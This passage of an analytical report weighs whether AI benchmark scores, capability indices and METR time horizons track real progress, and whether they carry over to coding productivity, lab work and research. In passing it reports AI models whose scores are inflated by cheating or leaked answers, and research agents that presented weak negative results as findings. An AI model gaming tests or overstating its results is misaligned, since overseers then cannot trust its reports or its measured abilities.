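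| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Faulty tests are more often saturated | The faulty tests are about 21 months older on average |

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The trend with age alone is weak, though. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. If the three age groups are about the same size, that difference amounts to two or three benchmarks.

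Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for a fixed test until the leading models score almost the same. An equally plausible explanation is that a test written in 2019 was designed for that year's models, so today's models would be near its ceiling even if nobody had optimised for it since. The age trend therefore fits both real progress and training for the test.

The result for test size comes partly from the formula. If a 500-item test has an index of 0.80, a test with 8,000 items and exactly the same top scores has an index of 0.41. The larger test separates the models more reliably, but this is not evidence of how the models improved.

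The result for private tests has attracted attention because it contradicts common advice. Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides list private test sets first among myths about what prevents saturation. But four private benchmarks are too few to show that privacy doesn't help. If privacy made no difference, about two of the four would be expected to be saturated. If it halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two were saturated.

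If a larger sample confirmed that models saturate private tests as quickly as public ones, that would favour the view that saturation reflects progress, because leaked questions couldn't explain the result. But Akhtar and colleagues think developers can still learn what a private test is like and prepare for it, so the result wouldn't settle the matter.

The evidence that expert-written tests last longer is better, but it may also be temporary. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, remained unsaturated in the data. Yet the slides also cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a test on which models stalled until a new type of model arrived.

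The statistical model that combines all the properties accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is easy to get with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks. The categories are also sensitive to the number of models used, as well as to the noise setting. If the index uses the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stay in the same category.

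### Why old tests look solved and new ones don't

Deveci and Ataman used a simpler definition in their survey of 52 reasoning benchmarks, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scored at least 80%. By that standard, 27 were saturated, most of them tests of mathematics, general knowledge, common sense or reading. Coding tests and tests of skills such as tool use were much less likely to be saturated.

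Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but their numbers don't quite support this. Ten of the unsaturated benchmarks came out before 2025, so even if all 27 saturated ones did too, models had surpassed at most 73% of these older benchmarks.

Deveci and Ataman also see an accelerating cycle of new benchmarks and saturation. But unsaturated benchmarks would be mostly recent even if saturation were not speeding up. Suppose every benchmark took exactly 18 months to saturate. At the end of August 2025, when they gathered their data, every unsaturated benchmark would have dated from the end of February 2024 or later. To show that benchmarks are saturating faster, researchers would need to measure how long each one took to saturate and allow for the new ones that haven't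 saturated yet.

### Do shorter lifetimes show acceleration?

Newer benchmarks in this report seem to saturate faster. MMLU took 39 months to reach 90%, whereas FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months to go from about 5% to 97.6%.

Converting the scores to ability with the formula used earlier for GPQA makes the contrast look even greater. The best score on MMLU rose by about 2.4 units of ability, while the best score on Tier 4 rose by about 6.6 units in much less time. Progress on Tier 4 was more than seven times as fast in units per year.

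There are several reasons not to believe that number. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems partway through Tier 4's rise, while MMLU's faulty questions still hold its scores down. More importantly, a unit of ability isn't the same size on both tests. Some tests separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, so a more complete formula includes a steepness, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

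A model needs to gain 5.9 units of ability to go from 5% to 95% on a test with slope a = 1, but only 2.9 units when a = 2. If ability grows at a constant rate, models cover that range on the steeper test in half the time. Epoch AI likewise says that real benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly.

Benchmark makers have good reason to build steep tests because they want to distinguish between current models. Shorter benchmark lifetimes can therefore come from faster progress, steeper tests, or tests that start closer to what models can already do.

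### Scores have no natural unit

Benchmark scores can rank models without measuring how much better one is than another. Claims that progress is speeding up depend on the size of each improvement, so they need a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Percentage points aren't such a scale, as the S-shaped curve in the first section showed.

The ability formula doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose that ability rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 3. We can replace every ability and every difficulty with a new number, e (about 2.7) raised to the power of the old one. If c is the new number for a model and d is the new number for a test, the formula becomes:

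P = cᵃ / (cᵃ + dᵃ)

This version predicts exactly the same scores for every model on every test, but ability now goes from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress that was steady on the old scale is exponential on the new one, and no set of test results can show which scale is right.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale. If the growth rate of ability abruptly doubles, it still doubles at that point under any smooth change of scale. But results are noisy and models come out months apart, so a sudden break is hard to tell from a gradual curve, which a change of scale can create or remove. The scale can also change abruptly if the tests change at the same time as the models.

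### How the Capabilities Index joins tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to track progress beyond the ceiling of any single benchmark. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, which can compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI's list of publications includes a November 2026 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, which builds uncertainty into the estimates.

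An invented example shows how the joining works. Test A has a difficulty of 0, and both tests have a steepness of 1.

1. An old model takes only test A and scores 27%, so its ability is −1.
2. A middle model scores 73% on test A, so its ability is 1.
3. The middle model scores 12% on test B, which means that test B is 2 units above its ability, at a difficulty of 3.
4. A new model takes only test B and scores 50%, so its ability is 3.

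The method puts the old and new models 4 units apart, although they never took the same test. This result depends on the middle model, which links the two tests. Suppose leaked answers had raised the middle model's score on test A from 50% to 73%. The middle model's true ability would be 0, the true difficulty of test B would be 2, and the new model would be only 3 units ahead of the old one. A leak in an old test can therefore exaggerate the ability of a newer model that never took it. With 41 benchmarks and many models, a single leak matters less, but leaks that affect many old tests wouldn't cancel out.

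Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that its absolute values mean nothing by themselves. It also calls the scale linear, so in theory a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" wherever it happens. This holds only under the S-shaped curve the method assumes. The relabelled formula above would fit the same scores but give different distances between models.

### The speed-up in 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI notes a similar change in METR's time horizon, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

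The index's estimates go back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that those from before 2023, which cover almost half of the slower period, are very uncertain. The evidence for a speed-up doesn't depend only on those early estimates. Epoch AI also tested four measures by fitting several types of curve to each and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward, three of the four had sped up: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from maths benchmarks.

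Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions for these three measures. This suggests that progress sped up once and then stayed at the faster pace. Epoch AI reports that the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without extended reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. The gap may be noise, since the 90% uncertainty interval for o1-mini, one of those first models, is about 5 points wide, or about four months of progress at the new pace. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

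A more serious problem is that the tests changed too. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The more the index relies on such benchmarks, the more its measure of general capability reflects the strengths of reasoning models. Part of the speed-up could come from this shift. Recalculating the index with the mix of subjects held constant could test this.

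### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon uses a unit that people understand without any statistics. METR times how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon, the model's chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

With a steepness of 1 and a horizon of 4 hours, a model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. This is the relabelled ability formula with h in place of c and t in place of d. The Capabilities Index and the time horizon therefore show much the same kind of progress on different scales, which is why the index's graph looks like a straight line and the horizon's curves steeply upward.

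Time horizons measured in hours have a true zero, and one can be twice as long as another, but equal increases in hours aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. METR estimates horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier progress. In doublings, it is about 1.3, compared with about 13 between the two-second horizon of 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5. Doublings seem the more sensible unit, because a slightly harder task can take a person many times as long.

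The most capable models are now too strong for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Globaïa, a group that makes science visualisations, puts the horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A model that succeeds on nearly every task in the set could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, so the measure has a ceiling, as percentage scores do, although it was meant to avoid one.

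METR's task set also combines very short software actions with longer tasks, but the formula uses a single steepness for all of them. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, growth in the horizon would appear to speed up when models moved on to them, even if ability kept growing at the same rate. This measure and the Capabilities Index could therefore both show a false speed-up in 2024 for similar reasons, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a real one than it seems.

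The table compares how the three kinds of measure handle the main objections.

| Objection | Score on one benchmark | Capabilities Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores hit a ceiling | Applies | Avoided while people keep adding harder tests | Applies above about 16 hours |
| There is no natural unit | Applies | Applies, because the assumed curve sets the distances | Partly avoided, since hours are real but may not match ability |
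| People chose the tasks | Applies | Applies, and the mix has changed over time | Applies, and most tasks involve software |
| Leaks, faults or cheating distort scores | Applies | Applies, though one bad test has less influence | Applies, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show |

More recent evidence on acceleration has the same weaknesses. Globaïa reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend accompanying this estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Globaïa adds that METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

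### What beaten forecasts show

In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. They included MMLU and MATH, the larger test that MATH 500 comes from. The forecasts for June 2022 compare with the results as follows:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
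| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images altered to fool models | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected models to take until 2025 to reach about 50% on MATH. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the best score on the 500-problem version is now 99.2%, compared with 6.9% when MATH came out in 2021. But progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters had predicted.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In 2026, it similarly said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

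These results show that forecasters who expected scores to rise slowly were wrong, which is a good reason to distrust similar forecasts now. The results don't show that the benchmarks were valid, because scores can exceed a forecast when models get better at mathematics, when answers leak, or when developers train for the test.

Models soon solved most of the problems in GSM8K at a smaller size than its makers had estimated they would need, but it took a test with new questions to show that most of the gain was real. Forecasters could avoid this difficulty by predicting scores on questions that nobody has written yet.

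### Comparing how models solve easy questions

Researchers may also be able to measure progress on a saturated benchmark by having a language model compare correct solutions to predict how models will do on harder questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tried this method on GPQA and other tests.

For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for predictions from saturated scores alone. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since the typical errors were about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability, a reduction of a bit more than half.

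The baseline was also weak. When all models answer every question correctly, their scores don't show which is better, so the baseline gave each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. Even so, three other methods, including one that graded each solution separately, didn't reliably beat it when the researchers combined all the subjects. The pairwise comparisons beat it by a statistically significant margin only in coding and cybersecurity.

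The method's largest failure came in mathematics in early 2025, when the first widely available reasoning models arrived. The average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in that period but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the method underestimated their ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a steepness of 1, a model with that much more ability than estimated would solve 89% to 95% of a set of problems it was expected to solve half of. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the length of the new solutions wasn't the whole problem.

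The method learns from earlier models how solutions relate to ability, and that relationship changed when reasoning models appeared. In early 2025, it would have missed much of the jump in mathematics that those models brought. It did well on models that were simply more capable than the earlier ones, and in coding it beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is therefore better suited to tracking steady progress than to detecting a sudden acceleration.

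## Whether high scores carried over to work outside the tests

People on both sides of the dispute say that the real check is whether higher-scoring models help people get more done, but results at work depend on much more than the model. Suppose that a share u of a company's programmers use AI, that writing code takes up a share s of their time, and that AI makes them write it k times as fast. The average time saved is then:

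time saved = u × s × (1 − 1/k)

If half of a company's programmers use AI, coding takes 30% of each programmer's time, and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the company saves 13.5% of its programmers' time. If AI makes coding twenty times as fast, the saving rises only to about 14%. A strong model can therefore produce a small gain at work if few people use it or if it helps with only a small part of the job.

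Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the US and that this has raised programmers' code output by 3.6%. The AI code may be of little use, or it may mostly replace code that people would have written anyway. Large gains can also mislead, because staff who know managers count their code changes can split the same work into more changes.

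### Experienced developers in early 2025

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

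With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results work out as follows:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

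Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The projects were large and old, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output.

A slowdown is compatible with a good benchmark score. A score on SWE-bench Verified shows how often a model fixes an issue by itself, while the trial measured whether it saves time for an expert who could have fixed the issue anyway. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a task. Trying AI first costs 15 minutes of prompting and checking. If the result is usable, tidying it up takes another 30 minutes, and if it isn't, the expert still has to spend the full 60. If p is the share of usable results, the average time is:

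15 + 30p + 60(1 − p)

The expert loses three minutes a task when 40% of the results are usable, breaks even at 50%, and saves nine minutes at 80%. A moderate improvement in the model can therefore turn a slowdown into a speed-up.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. They often wrote working code that developers couldn't use as it stood, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality. METR later found the same problem in patches for SWE-bench Verified.

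Becker and colleagues caution against generalising from their setting. They say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know.

### METR's second trial

METR (2026) started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

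METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide most of the effect. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a 47% saving. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial measures no saving.

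METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made selection bias worse. Some developers found it hard to say how long any one task had taken because they ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers probably got a larger speed-up by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### A company that tried to double its output

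Company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers, but the developers in them aren't randomly assigned to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

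By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI itself multiplied output by only 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then grew with further use. That later growth is harder to attribute to AI, because productive people may use it more.

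The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the company also changed how it checked them:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

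Merged pull requests therefore received less human scrutiny in 2026 than before. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues didn't measure what the extra code achieved, and their data can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the slowdown that METR measured on mature projects, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

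The company placed no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on a typical company's gains. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from lines of code to the software people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

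A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Measure | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with all three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages of the work that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for one stage:

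output = ( ½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³ )^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI's part raises output by 21%, and making it unlimited raises output by only 26%. If that output then goes into a second stage of the same kind, the 26% shrinks to 10%. (The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration.)

Code review takes time partly because people can't trust the models' code. A model whose patches maintainers would accept unchanged would speed up review. Part of what looks like a human limit may therefore be a weakness in the models that tests don't measure when they only check whether code works.

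Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses.

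### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that model parts of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

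The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The groups differ by one person, so the trial provides little evidence of AI's true effect. The AI group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

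Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

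The models' test results had suggested a stronger effect than the trial showed. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology tests covering laboratory protocols, virology and DNA assembly, and report that leading models had outperformed experts on such tests. GPT-5, which became available for the last two weeks of the trial, scores about 85% on GPQA.

Several differences between an exam and a laboratory could explain the contrast. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. But some of the failures came from errors by the models, which often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

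### Agents on unpublished research questions

When an AI agent works alone, its results don't depend on the user's skill. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing credits to write a paper on each question. The agents couldn't look up the answers, because the original papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

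The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, close to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They used less than half of their model budget.

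The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never accepted either paper in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents also had only six days for questions on which the authors had spent months, but both agents stopped with hours left.

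Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. The agents failed mostly at deciding what to test and when to start again. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the questions are supplied and a computer can check the answers. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that a high score on checkable problems can coexist with poor research judgement.

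### Is the gap closing?

None of these studies repeated the same measurement on successive models with everything else held fixed, so the evidence about the trend is weaker than the evidence that a gap existed.

| Study | Models or tools | Age in late 2026 | Gap between scores and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | More than 18 months | Wide when measured |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025 | About a year | Probably shrinking, by an unknown amount |
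| He and colleagues | Up to Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least eight months | Unknown, because the value of the code wasn't measured |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | Up to four years | Not shrinking between coding activity and releases |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | More than a year | Unknown, since no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Months | Unknown, though wide for recent models |

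In the Demirer results, newer tools produced more releases, but a smaller share of the extra coding reached users. The percentage gain in releases was more than a quarter of the percentage gain in commits with autocomplete, and a sixth with all three generations of tools.

He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of longer use. They added a made-up model release, dated August 2025, to their analysis, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. Their data therefore can't show whether the later gains came from better models or from developers learning to use them.

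Other measures of the trend are less direct. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the developers in the first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Respondents also judged 2025 from memory, so their current enthusiasm may have shaped both answers.

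Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these hours, which measure the effort the code would have required and can be high even if the code is of little use.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good, and as concise, as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines but published only 1.3 times as many releases.
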